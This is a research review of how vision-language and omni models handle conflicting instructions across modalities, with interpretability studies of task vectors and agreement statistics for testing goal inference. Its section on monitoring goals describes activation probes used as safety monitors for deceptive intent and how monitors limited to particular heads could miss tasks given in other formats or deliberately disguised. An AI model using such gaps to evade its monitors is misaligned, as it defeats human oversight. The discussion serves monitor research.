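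The researchers then placed a sentence between the rule and the test. "The letter eats crumbs", which follows the rule, barely changed the probabilities. "The mouse eats crumbs", which uses "mouse" normally, made "mouse" the more likely ending again. When the rule instead made "mouse" mean "letter", the sentence "The letter eats crumbs" reversed the rule's effect. Without any rule, these sentences made little difference.

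A model that switches back to "mouse" may still be following the rule, which covers how to read "letter" but doesn't forbid calling a mouse a mouse. Both endings are therefore acceptable. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that their instruction was about interpretation while their test measured word choice. They tested one model, which answered without reasoning. The result shows that a single example can change how a model applies a rule, but not that the model misunderstood what the person wanted.

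### Captions against images

Most research on conflicts between modalities uses pictures with false captions. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025), a model might see a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and have to say either what is in the image or what the caption says. The question names the source to use, so the test measures whether a model can follow a stated priority.

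Almost all of the four models tested, each with about seven billion parameters, did worse when given two conflicting sources than when given only the source they needed. In most of their errors, they reported the other source. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision tended to report the image even when the question was about the caption. LLaVA-1.5 favoured the caption on two of the five datasets. Qwen2.5-VL also favoured the caption on two datasets of small pictures, but was balanced on the rest.

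These models still encoded what both sources said. Hua and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and could recover both the pictured object and the one in the caption. Another probe could detect with close to 100% accuracy in the final layers whether the two matched. *Who is In Charge?* found something similar for conflicts between a developer's and a user's instructions. The model encoded the conflict early on but did not reliably resolve it in the developer's favour. Probes show only that the information is present, though, and the model may not use it.

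Hua and colleagues also looked for attention heads that affect which source the model reports. They multiplied the output of one head at a time by a number between −10 and 10 and watched how Qwen2.5-VL's answers changed. Strengthening some heads always favoured the same source, either the image or the caption. Strengthening a more useful kind, which they call router heads, favoured whichever source the question asked for. They found one router head using a single dataset, and multiplying its output by ten also improved the model's answers on all the other datasets except a set of bird pictures with captions about colour.

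Larger models are much better at using the requested source. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, tested 11 open models, showing the image first in half the trials and the caption first in the other half. They scored each model by its selectivity:

selectivity = share of answers from the requested source − share from the other source

The calculation leaves out answers that match neither source. A model that uses the requested source 80% of the time scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to the maximum of 1, while InstructBLIP scored below zero.

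Part of this ability depends on labels. When the researchers removed or swapped the markers that identify the image and the caption, three of the best models could still report the image, but their accuracy in reporting the caption fell to about chance. Qwen2.5-VL-32B could find the written part without a label when the researchers called it "the text", but relied heavily on the label when they called it "the document". A person who tells a robot to follow a note rather than a photo should therefore probably label the note as a note.

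The order of the sources can also affect which one a model follows, as *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) found with images, speech and text. The study also criticises an earlier comparison for moving the task instructions along with the evidence. An apparent preference for text may therefore be a preference for whatever came first or was next to the instructions.

### Why models miss conflicts between text and images

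In those caption tests, the question told the model which source to use. *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* (Wu, Kale and Raghunathan, 2025) did not specify a source and tested whether models would notice the contradiction. Each problem had three versions, with two conflicting texts, two conflicting images, or a text that conflicted with an image. Models noticed 90% of conflicts within one modality, but as few as 3% of conflicts between text and images. These figures are extremes and probably come from different comparisons, because the largest drop the paper reports is 65%.

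The models noticed conflicts between two images about as easily as conflicts between two texts, so poor vision can't explain why they were worse at noticing conflicts between an image and a text. Telling them to report any conflict helped, but the gap remained. The models also compared two English passages or two Chinese passages much better than an English passage with a Chinese one.

Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to attention. An attention head gives each piece of the input a score s and a weight equal to eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all the pieces. Suppose every piece of an image scores 2 lower than every piece of text. If the input contains only images, the difference cancels out and the weights don't change. If half the pieces are text and half are image, the images together get e⁻² / (1 + e⁻²), or 12% of the attention. The model then answers mostly from the text and can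 do little to compare it with the images.

One test of whether this causes the failure added a constant to the neglected source's attention scores. Models then detected up to 43 percentage points more of the conflicts between languages. The gain for conflicts between text and images was smaller, at 18 points, so attention may be only part of the explanation there.

More training on text and images separately doesn't help, because the shortfall only has an effect when both are present. Wu and colleagues instead combined existing text and image exercises into single training examples. This reduced the imbalance and improved performance on several tests of vision and language, without requiring new examples of conflicts.

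Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two open models, all now old. *CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) tested somewhat newer models on 1,289 photographs whose captions each had one detail wrong. The models could choose an answer that fitted the image, one that fitted the caption, one that fitted neither, or "Conflicting information – cannot answer".

| Model | Reported the conflict | Followed the image | Followed the caption |
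|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 63.9% | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| InternVL 1.5 | 16.7% | 25.5% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.6% | 69.6% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 7.5% | 75.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3.8% | 81.5% | 12.8% |

The two strongest models usually reported the conflict, while several weaker ones answered from the image. A general bias towards text can't explain that pattern, so if uneven attention to text and images is the cause, some models must favour text and others images.

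The prompt in *CLASH* told the models to choose the conflict option if the image and the description disagreed, so the high scores don't show that GPT-5 and Gemini would mention a conflict unprompted. InstructBLIP's score is also less impressive than it looks, because the model answered only 43% of questions correctly in an added test where the captions matched the photographs. Conflicts about position were harder than conflicts about objects and their properties, and GPT-5 reported only 68% of them. Many instructions to robots are about position, such as which side of a plate the fork should go on.

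Training can teach a model to report conflicts without making it report them where there are none. Popordanoska and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on about 15,000 examples, with roughly equal numbers of conflicting and matching captions. In free-form answers, the share of conflicts it detected rose from 0% to 77%. It still answered 91% of the questions about matching captions correctly. Training on twice as many examples, with the poor ones left in, raised detection to only 52%.

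### From facts to goals

Almost all of these image tests concern facts. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) gives examples from current benchmarks, such as an object's colour or whether a picture shows fruit or flowers. Those questions have the same answer whoever is asking, but the right choice between the shelf and the windowsill depends on what the person wants.

Some mismatches are also normal when a source describes a goal. A goal image is supposed to differ from the camera view, because it shows the change the robot has to make. If the instruction is to put the mug on the shelf, a picture of the mug on the desk conflicts with it only if the picture is the goal image, not if it shows the present scene. A robot that stopped to flag every mismatch would stop before every task. Hua and colleagues tested a simple form of the ability to track which image has which role, and that ability should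 carry over to goals better than a habit of reporting contradictions. The attention imbalance should also matter, since a robot that barely uses the photograph can't notice that it shows the windowsill.

*Render Before Reading* (2026) is the closest test of conflicting goals. It gave six models one instruction in typed text and an incompatible one in an image of text. The models could follow either kind alone, but when given both, they followed the typed instruction more often, by a factor of 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 300 for Kimi-K2.6. The researchers varied the order, so the models were not just following whichever instruction came first.

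Preferring typed text is partly reasonable, because words in a picture are often part of the scene. A photograph of a door marked "Push" is seldom a request to push it. But the preference would be a mistake if the person had photographed a sticky note to give the robot its instructions. The photograph and a typed copy of the note give the same information about the goal only if the reader knows that the person meant both as instructions.

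Mutually exclusive goals may also be rare in training. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) divides tasks into goals and constraints and argues that the data used to teach models to rank instructions neglect conflicts between two goals. The choice between the shelf and the windowsill is a conflict between two goals, while a rule about the laptop is a constraint.

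No published experiment seems to have given a robot a goal image that contradicts its instruction, although one could easily have gone unnoticed. Existing robot tests make the instruction conflict with something else. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) uses instructions that the robot can't carry out in the scene it faces. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) changes the command when the gripper is already close to another object, and its robot switched to the new target after a brief delay. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) comes closer by using a conflicting visual tag, although the tag was a shortcut that had predicted the task during training, not a picture of the goal. One of the two training methods left the robot so dependent on the tag that it failed two-fifths of its trials when the cues conflicted.

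Poor goal images did little harm to the Octo robot policy when it also had a correct instruction. This indirect evidence suggests that Octo would probably put the mug on the shelf if the instruction named the shelf and the image showed the windowsill. But a poor image may just be unclear, so the result doesn't establish which goal Octo would pursue if the instruction and the image were equally clear.

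## Whether a model forms one internal representation of a task

A robot that puts a mug on a shelf when given either a sentence or a photograph may be converting both into the same internal representation of the task, or it may have learned two separate routines that happen to produce the same result. If it uses one representation, a habit learned from sentences should carry over to photographs, whereas separate routines could go wrong independently. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by looking inside models.

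### Activations, attention heads and patching

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are short pieces of text or image, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that holds the model's working result so far. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and each head adds its output to a running total. Leaving out some rescaling, the activation after layer l is

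h_l = h_(l−1) + Σ_j a_lj + m_l

where a_lj is the output of head j in that layer and m_l is the output of a part of the layer that processes each token separately.

Patching shows how an activation affects a model's behavior. Researchers save an activation from a run on one input, then use it to replace the activation at the same place in a run on a second input. If the model then handles the second input the way the first input required, the saved activation must have carried that information in a form the model can use.

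### A task vector that works across formats

*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2025) used patching on six simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital or the word for a baby animal. It expressed each task as an instruction, as text examples ("Greece : Athens") and as image examples, with a flag in place of the country's name.

To transfer a task from text to images, the researchers gave the model five text examples and saved the activation at the colon just before the next answer. They call this activation a task vector. They then showed the model a new picture, such as a flag, with no examples or instruction, and replaced the activation at the same layer and position with the task vector. If the model answered "Rome" to an Italian flag, the vector had conveyed the task of naming a country's capital. The table gives average accuracy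 on the pictures. LLaVA-v1.5 can't learn from image examples.

| What the model received with the picture | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Text examples in the prompt | 18% | 9% | 18% |
| Task vector from text examples | 32% | 31% | 51% |
| Image examples in the prompt | – | 18% | 43% |
| Task vector from image examples | – | 20% | 31% |

Text examples in the prompt did little better than always giving the most common answer in the examples, which would score 14%. The same examples worked far better as a single vector. In Idefics2, the vector also did better than image examples in the prompt, but only because of the baby animals task, where the vector scored 62% and the image examples scored 12%. On the other five tasks, the vector averaged 48% and the image examples averaged 49%.

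Patching in one activation can work better than giving the model the full examples it came from. With the examples in the prompt, the models often just described the picture or repeated part of the input. They had formed a task vector while reading the examples but didn't apply it to the picture, and patching made them do so.

Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, found a similar failure in newer models. The models had to find the odd one out among several objects, and four examples showed whether to go by shape or by colour. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 88% when the examples and questions were given as text and 64% when they were given as images. The gap was smaller in larger models, at 4 points for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen and 11 for Gemma-3-27B.

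In the middle layers, the models linked each example's label to the correct object in its picture, even in trials they went on to fail. The token that produces the answer took almost no information from the examples until later layers, where the links had become less reliable. When Wang and Li spread the models' attention evenly over the images, three of the four models lost most of the benefit of the examples. The fourth fell to 0%, which suggests that the change damaged more than its use of examples.

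### How much the formats share

If the task vector were the same whatever the format, its source wouldn't affect how well it worked. Luo and colleagues tested all four combinations of text and images in Idefics2:

| Source of the task vector | Text questions | Image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Text examples | 65% | 51% |
| Image examples | 42% | 31% |

Vectors from text examples worked better for both kinds of question. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples give a noisier vector because the model first has to recognise what each picture shows. They also translated each vector into its highest-scoring words. When the task was to name a food's flavour, the vector from text gave "flavor", "taste" and "mild", while the vector from images gave "yes", "none" and "anger".

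Instructions also produced usable vectors. When the scoring ignored capitalization, a vector from one instruction did about as well as a vector from five text examples, and the average of the two did better than either. Swapping two letters in the instruction reduced accuracy only slightly, from 39% to 35%.

The vectors seem to come largely from language training. Idefics2 was built from a text-only model, Mistral, and task vectors taken from Mistral reached 52% accuracy in Idefics2, matching Idefics2's own vectors. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) reports a weaker effect of the same kind on harder problems. Vectors extracted from text-only reasoning problems raised the average scores of two vision-language models on problems with images by 1.7 and 1.2 points.

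A task vector can override a task already in the prompt. Luo and colleagues asked a model one question about a picture and supplied a conflicting question either in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, or as a patched vector. The model attempted the conflicting question 9% of the time with the system prompt and 36% with the vector. For creative requests, such as inventing a book title, the figures were 6% and 65%.

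These results show that formats can share a usable signal, but they don't show how precisely that signal specifies the task. The vector for capital cities favours words such as "cities" and "headquarters". A vector for "name the largest city" would also give the right answer for Greece and Italy, but it would fail for Turkey, whose largest city is Istanbul and whose capital is Ankara. A model could infer one of these tasks from text examples and the other from image examples, and its answers would still match for most countries.

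### Different heads for demonstrations and instructions

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared demonstrations with instructions in text-only models and reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They used function vectors, which Todd and colleagues had introduced for demonstrations. A function vector adds up the outputs of only a few attention heads, whereas Luo and colleagues took the whole activation at one token.

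To choose the heads, the researchers first run the model on prompts that it answers correctly and average each head's output for the task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that Japan might go with Santiago, which hides the task. Next they replace one head's output with its average from the correct runs. The head's causal score is the resulting change in the probability of the right answer:

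score(l, j) = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, a_lj replaced by ā_lj) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

Here ā_lj is the head's average output. If the probability of "Cairo" rises from 10% to 11.5%, the score is 0.015, which is typical of the best heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The function vector for task t is the sum of the average outputs of the 20 heads with the highest scores across all tasks:

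v_t = Σ ā_lj(t), over the top 20 heads

Davidson and colleagues extended the method to instructions by replacing the shuffled examples with text containing no useful information about the task, such as a passage from Wikipedia. They tested it on about 50 simple tasks, including antonyms and translation. When the best models received no instruction, adding a function vector derived from instructions raised their accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

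The top 20 attention heads for demonstrations were mostly different from the top 20 for instructions. The two sets shared 7 heads in each of the two Llama 3.2 3B models and 4 in each of the two Llama 3.1 8B models, which is still much more than chance. Two random sets of 20 would share about 0.6 heads on average in the 3B models, which have 672 heads (20 × 20 / 672), and about 0.4 in the 8B models, which have 1,024.

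The researchers also built function vectors from the heads chosen for one format and the outputs recorded with the other. Accuracy fell in every case, but usually less when they combined instruction heads with demonstration outputs than when they combined demonstration heads with instruction outputs. They conclude that instructions rely on heads that play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while the main demonstration heads are less useful for instructions.

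The causal scores give this asymmetry only partial support. The table shows them multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Demonstration heads, given demonstrations | Instruction heads, given demonstrations | Instruction heads, given instructions | Demonstration heads, given instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.9 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 25.6 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
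| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 14.7 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 1.9 |

In every model, instruction heads score higher with demonstrations than demonstration heads do with instructions. Davidson and colleagues point out that demonstrations don't inflate every score, since a typical head scores lower with them. But the best heads score higher with demonstrations. In Llama 3.2 3B, instruction heads reach 21% of the demonstration heads' score with demonstrations, whereas demonstration heads reach 50% of the instruction heads' score with instructions. The asymmetry reverses in all four models when scores are compared in this relative way, so the swapped vectors are the better evidence for it.

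Adding both function vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests they carry different information. However, adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from making a larger change to the model's activations.

### Whether the findings conflict

Luo and colleagues studied vision-language models on six tasks, and Davidson and colleagues studied text-only models on about 50. The most important difference is probably that they measured different things. An activation is a running total of what the model's components add, so different attention heads can produce the same activation. For example, if demonstrations make one head add the numbers (2, 1) and instructions make a different head add (2, 1), the two formats share no heads but produce the same activation.

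Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, show that the measured overlap between instructions and examples depends heavily on how heads are selected. They reported their main results on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the models in which Davidson and colleagues found only 4 shared heads out of 20. They translated each head's output into words and selected heads whose words described the task, rather than ranking heads by causal score. For "The capital city of Japan is", one such head favoured "cities", and for "The antonym of push is", another favoured "opposite". On average, instructions and examples shared 73% of these heads.

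Their criterion was lenient, since a head counted if, in as few as 10% of the prompts, one of its top ten words came from a list of words describing the task. But the shared heads also affected behaviour in similar ways. When the researchers patched in the heads' average outputs, outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not. The heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so in some tasks other parts of the model account for most of it.

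The same heads help explain how a model infers the wrong task. Yang and colleagues gave a model the examples "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea" and asked about "Bluesmobile", a car made by Dodge. The intended task was to name the producer, but the missile example also fits naming the country, and the model answered "America". Such ambiguous examples weakened the heads for the intended task and strengthened those for the competing one. In other prompts that the model had answered incorrectly, strengthening the heads for the intended task corrected some of the answers.

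But different heads producing the same vector can't be the whole explanation. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026, *Causality ≠ Invariance*) tested larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They presented seven relations, such as antonyms, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They built the function vectors for all three formats from the same heads, but the open and multiple-choice vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles, meaning they had almost nothing in common.

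The researchers then looked for heads whose outputs were similar across prompts that used the same relation, whatever the format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. In each of the four models, the top five heads for concept vectors did not overlap with the top five for function vectors.

To compare the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French, then asked Llama 3.1 70B about "salty". The model favoured the French translation and gave the antonym, "sweet", a 2% chance. The table shows which answers gained most when the researchers added each vector.

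| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| Open questions in French | Beginnings of French words, up 31 and 27 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The function vectors encoded the format as well as the task. The concept vectors had much more consistent effects, but these were usually smaller across all the tests. Concept vectors also had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the task, so they can strengthen a task the prompt already demonstrates but can't introduce one. These models therefore have a representation of the task that is largely independent of format, but it isn't the main influence on their answers.

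Two vectors can also point in very different directions and still affect a model's answers in similar ways. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL's vectors for emotions in text had a cosine similarity of only about 0.24 with its vectors for emotions in images. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. Yet the text vectors changed the model's judgement of images almost as much as the image vectors did. This can happen when vectors differ mainly in ways that don't affect the answer. For example, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.2, but they are interchangeable if only the first number matters. So although van Sprang and colleagues found that more similar representations go with more consistent answers, there may be many exceptions.

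Counting shared heads has a weakness of its own. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied the activation at the end of an instruction, before the model reads the question. Patching it in at two layers together often helped more than the sum of the two separate effects:

f(x_i and x_j) ≥ f(x_i) + f(x_j)

Here f is the improvement from patching activation x_i, x_j or both. Two heads may likewise work only as a pair. Each would then have a causal score near zero and fall outside the top 20, so Davidson and colleagues could have missed heads that both formats use. They acknowledge that their method didn't find a common representation, but that they can't prove none exists.

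The evidence fits the view that models share part of the task information across formats and keep the rest in format-specific components. This evidence comes from short tasks with one-word answers, and none of these studies covers the frontier models tested in ICLWorld.

A model has to read a text and a picture of the same problem differently, so it can't use all the same steps for both. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) therefore divides the components that matter for a task into those that process the data, those that process the question and those that generate the answer. If the model used different components to read the text and the picture, that wouldn't be evidence that it had inferred different tasks.

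### Answers and disagreements in omni models

Omni models take text, images and audio. In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) examined what happens inside three of them when equivalent sounds and images lead to different answers. They presented each problem once as audio and once as an image, with the same question and four choices.

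They began by isolating the part of the activation that carries the answer. They trained a probe to predict from the final token's activation which letter the model would choose. The probe learns one direction per letter. Only the differences between letters affect its prediction, so four letters need three dimensions, which Cho and Park call the Answer Subspace. If the columns of Q are three perpendicular directions of length one that span it, the rest of the activation is

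r = h − QQᵀh

A second probe used r from the audio run and the image run to predict whether the two answers would differ. Its accuracy, adjusted for unequal numbers of agreements and disagreements, was 64% to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Two dimensions of r held most of this information.

Large changes within the Answer Subspace altered 83% to 100% of the models' answers. Equally large changes within the two dimensions that predicted disagreement had no more effect than changes in random directions, so the information in those dimensions did not cause the disagreement.

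Cho and Park also took problems on which the audio and image answers agreed and shifted the Answer Subspace in only one of the two runs. The answers then differed in 77% to 100% of cases, compared with 5% to 25% when they applied the same shift to both runs. This is not very surprising, since pushing only one answer towards another letter will usually make the two differ. The cause of disagreements that occur without a shift must lie earlier, in whatever leads the model to the two answers. The same shift at an earlier layer, before the probe could read the answer, changed at most 3% of answers.

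The Answer Subspace represents the answer the model is about to give, and since a model can reach the same letter by different rules, it is not a representation of the task either. When Cho and Park rearranged the choices among the letters, the subspace tracked the letter the model picked next at least 95% of the time. Hua and colleagues' router heads, which favour the source the question asks for, act earlier in the process.

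### What this means for monitoring goals

Developers want to read a model's goal from its activations before it acts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes used as safety monitors, which can detect signs of deceptive intent, often earlier than a classifier that reads the model's text. A probe trained on one format is useful for this only if it also works on the other formats.

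Luo and colleagues found that a task vector from text can make a model perform the same task on images. This gives some reason to expect that a monitor trained on text would detect some of the same signals when the task is given as pictures. But their image vectors were noisier, and a monitor looking for "flavor" could easily miss an image vector associated with "yes" and "none".

Davidson and colleagues found that only 4 to 7 of the 20 best heads for instructions were also among the 20 best for demonstrations, so a monitor limited to the demonstration heads would miss most of the instruction heads. They expect monitoring to be harder still when a prompt mixes formats or deliberately disguises the task. Monitoring across formats may still be possible, because a monitor can read the whole activation instead of selected heads.

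Concept vectors look like a better target for a monitor because they change less with the format, but they have little direct control over the model's answers. Similarly, the signal that best predicted disagreement in Cho and Park's models had no effect on the answers. It also requires a run in each format, so it can't be used to predict from a single run whether the answer would have been different in another format. The best layer to examine also depends on the purpose, since *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that the layer where a probe reads a concept best is not the layer where changing the activation has the most effect.

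None of these experiments included a constraint like the one about the laptop. A probe for "the mug belongs on the shelf" could respond equally after the instruction and after the photograph, even if the model had dropped the clause about the laptop. The instruction contains a constraint that the photograph doesn't, so a model that interpreted both correctly should represent them differently. If a model's activations showed exactly the same goal after each, it would have either lost the constraint from the instruction or wrongly inferred it from the photograph.

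## How to test whether a model infers the same goal across modalities

Researchers can't yet tell from activations which goal a system has inferred, so a test has to rely mainly on what the system does. They usually compare formats by counting successes in each, but the results can differ on many individual cases even when the counts are equal.

### Why equal success rates are not agreement

A system can have the same success rate with text and video without succeeding on the same tasks. Suppose it attempts 100 tasks twice, once from text and once from video, and succeeds on 80 each time. The number of tasks it completes in both formats could be anywhere from 60, if it never fails the same task twice, to 80, if it fails the same 20 tasks both times.

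Counting the tasks with matching outcomes is better, but some outcomes match by chance. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of items even if their errors are unrelated, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare people's judgements, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

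Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used it to test whether people and image classifiers make mistakes on the same pictures. The classifiers agreed closely with one another but barely more than chance with people.

Suppose that 75 of the 100 tasks succeed in both formats and 15 fail in both. Another 5 succeed only with text and 5 only with video. Observed agreement is 0.90. If the outcomes were unrelated, both would succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. The table shows other ways to reach 80 successes in each format.

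| Succeed in both | Fail in both | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 75 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 80 | 20 | 1.00 | 1 |

Claude Opus 5.5's results on the computer tasks in ICLWorld are close to the third row. The success rates and matching outcomes that Liu and colleagues report give a kappa of about 0.69 for Opus and 0.55 for GPT-6 Astra.

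Kappa is undefined if the model succeeds every time in both formats, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes. It also can't be high if the success rates are far apart. According to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), a difference of d between the two rates limits kappa to (1 − d)² / (1 + d²). With Python, o3 solved 75.6% of the ConceptARC puzzles as text and 29.2% as images, so its kappa could not have exceeded 0.24 even if it had found the same rules in both formats.

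*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) criticises kappa as a poor estimator and discusses alternatives such as Holley and Guilford's G, the share of matches minus the share of mismatches. G is 0.80 for the example above, so researchers should publish the full counts along with whichever statistic they choose.

### Scoring the goal instead of the outcome

The 15 joint failures in the example count as agreement, but the system may have inferred a different wrong goal from each modality. Given a sentence, a robot might fail by carrying the mug straight over the laptop because it thinks any route will do. Given a film, it might fail by carrying the mug over a laptop on the front edge because it thinks it must follow that edge.

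Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct this fault with a measure called CAPA. Two wrong answers count as agreement only if they are the same wrong answer. With n possible answers and success rates p₁ and p₂, chance agreement becomes

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

CAPA needs only the model's chosen answers, though it can also use the probabilities the model gives to each answer. If every task has one intended goal and two wrong ones, chance agreement in the example is 0.64 + 0.04 / 2 = 0.66. With the same counts of successes and failures, the corrected agreement is 0.71 if the system pursued the same wrong goal in all 15 joint failures, and 0.26 if it pursued different wrong goals in all 15.

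Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, used a similar baseline to compare text with images. They gave 21 models the same problems in two standard notations, such as a chess position written as a line of text or shown as a picture of the board. GPT-5 answered 80.4% of the questions correctly from text and 63.2% from images, and its two answers matched on 62.7% of questions. With four choices per question, they would match about 53% of the time at those success rates if they were unrelated. Most of the models had agreement rates close to this kind of chance baseline, though all of them date from 2025 or earlier.

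SEAM and REST compare answers, as does the earlier *Cross-Modal Consistency in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), which measured the share of items with the same answer in both formats. A goal is harder to score than an answer, because a model can infer different goals from the two formats even when it succeeds in both, as in ICLWorld's Minesweeper task.

### Six steps and the errors they remove

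Every step in the table has a precedent, but no published study seems to combine all six to compare inferred goals.

| Step | Error it removes | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Match the specifications and check them with people | Blaming the system for information that one message lacks | Tang and colleagues match the notations, but without a check of this kind |
| 2. List the rival goals that each message leaves open | Treating every failure as the same failure | Beger and colleagues classify unintended rules |
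| 3. Use scenes where the rivals lead to different outcomes | Crediting a wrong goal that happens to give the right result | Fang and colleagues score which task the robot pursued |
| 4. Run a control with no specification, and ask for several goals in each scene | Mistaking a habit for agreement | Liu and colleagues do both |
| 5. Ask the system to state the goal before it acts | Mistaking poor execution for a wrong goal | Liu and colleagues ask a multiple-choice question |
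| 6. Repeat runs within each modality | Mistaking random variation for an effect of the format | Beger and colleagues repeat the text runs |

### Matching the specifications

Messages converted automatically from one format to another still need to be checked. *Cross-Modal Consistency in Multimodal Large Language Models* had people verify every converted item, because no converter is perfect. Even SEAM's notations differ slightly. The text for a chess position records whether each side may still castle, which a picture of the board can't always show. Tang and colleagues say this affects very few of the problems.

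For goals, the check should cover situations that the message doesn't show. The researcher gives each participant the message in one format, then asks what the system should do in several new scenes. If people who read the sentence choose different actions from people who watched the film, a system whose actions also differ between the two formats may have understood both messages correctly.

People can also agree because they share an assumption that neither message contains. Someone who sees only the photograph of the mug on the shelf may keep the mug away from the laptop out of common sense. The researcher can make the check stricter by using an arbitrary constraint, such as keeping the mug away from a blue mat instead of a laptop. People could then learn the constraint only from the message.

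Each format also needs several versions of the message, since a change of wording alone can alter what a robot does.

### Rival goals and the scenes that separate them

A researcher can find rival goals by asking which details of the message are accidental, which habits the training data would encourage and which shortcuts fit the examples. People's mistakes in the matching check may suggest more rival goals. The list will never be complete, so the scoring needs a category for behaviour that fits none of the listed goals.

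The researcher then designs scenes in which each rival goal leads to a visibly different outcome. One scene is often not enough, because a system could take the right route by luck or habit. Across several scenes, each goal produces its own pattern of outcomes, and a fixed habit will usually fail to match the pattern for the intended goal. The scenes should also differ from any in a demonstration, because a system that succeeds in a demonstrated scene may just be copying.

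The control with no specification shows what the system does by default. When Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 no instruction and mapped its grasps over 50 trials, it reached mainly for the object it had learned to handle in that scene. If a system behaves the same way without any message, its agreement across formats is little evidence that it inferred the goal from them. Asking for different goals in the same scene also tests whether the system uses the message, since a system that does must change its behavior.

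### Stated goals, model judges and probes

Asking a model to state the goal can help explain a failure. If a robot states the right constraint and then breaks it, the cause may be how it moves or how it applies what it has inferred. As in ICLWorld, the question should go to a separate copy of the conversation. But it should be open-ended, such as "What would count as doing this task correctly?", because a list of options could reveal the goal.

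A model's answer about what the goal is can't replace the behavioural test, as GPT-6 Astra's failures in ICLWorld's robot tasks show. A model could give the same correct answer after reading a sentence and after watching a film, yet act on a different goal in each case.

Someone also has to decide which goal an open-ended answer describes. Beger and colleagues relied on people for this and knew of no reliable automatic method. Agreement between pairs of people, measured by kappa, averaged 0.70.

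Using a language model as the judge is cheaper but adds errors. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts every time but were biased by the order of the answers, so a consistent judge can still be wrong. Raw agreement with people can also make a judge look better than it is. On one benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was 0.51. Part of that difference probably comes from ties, which the 84.9% figure leaves out.

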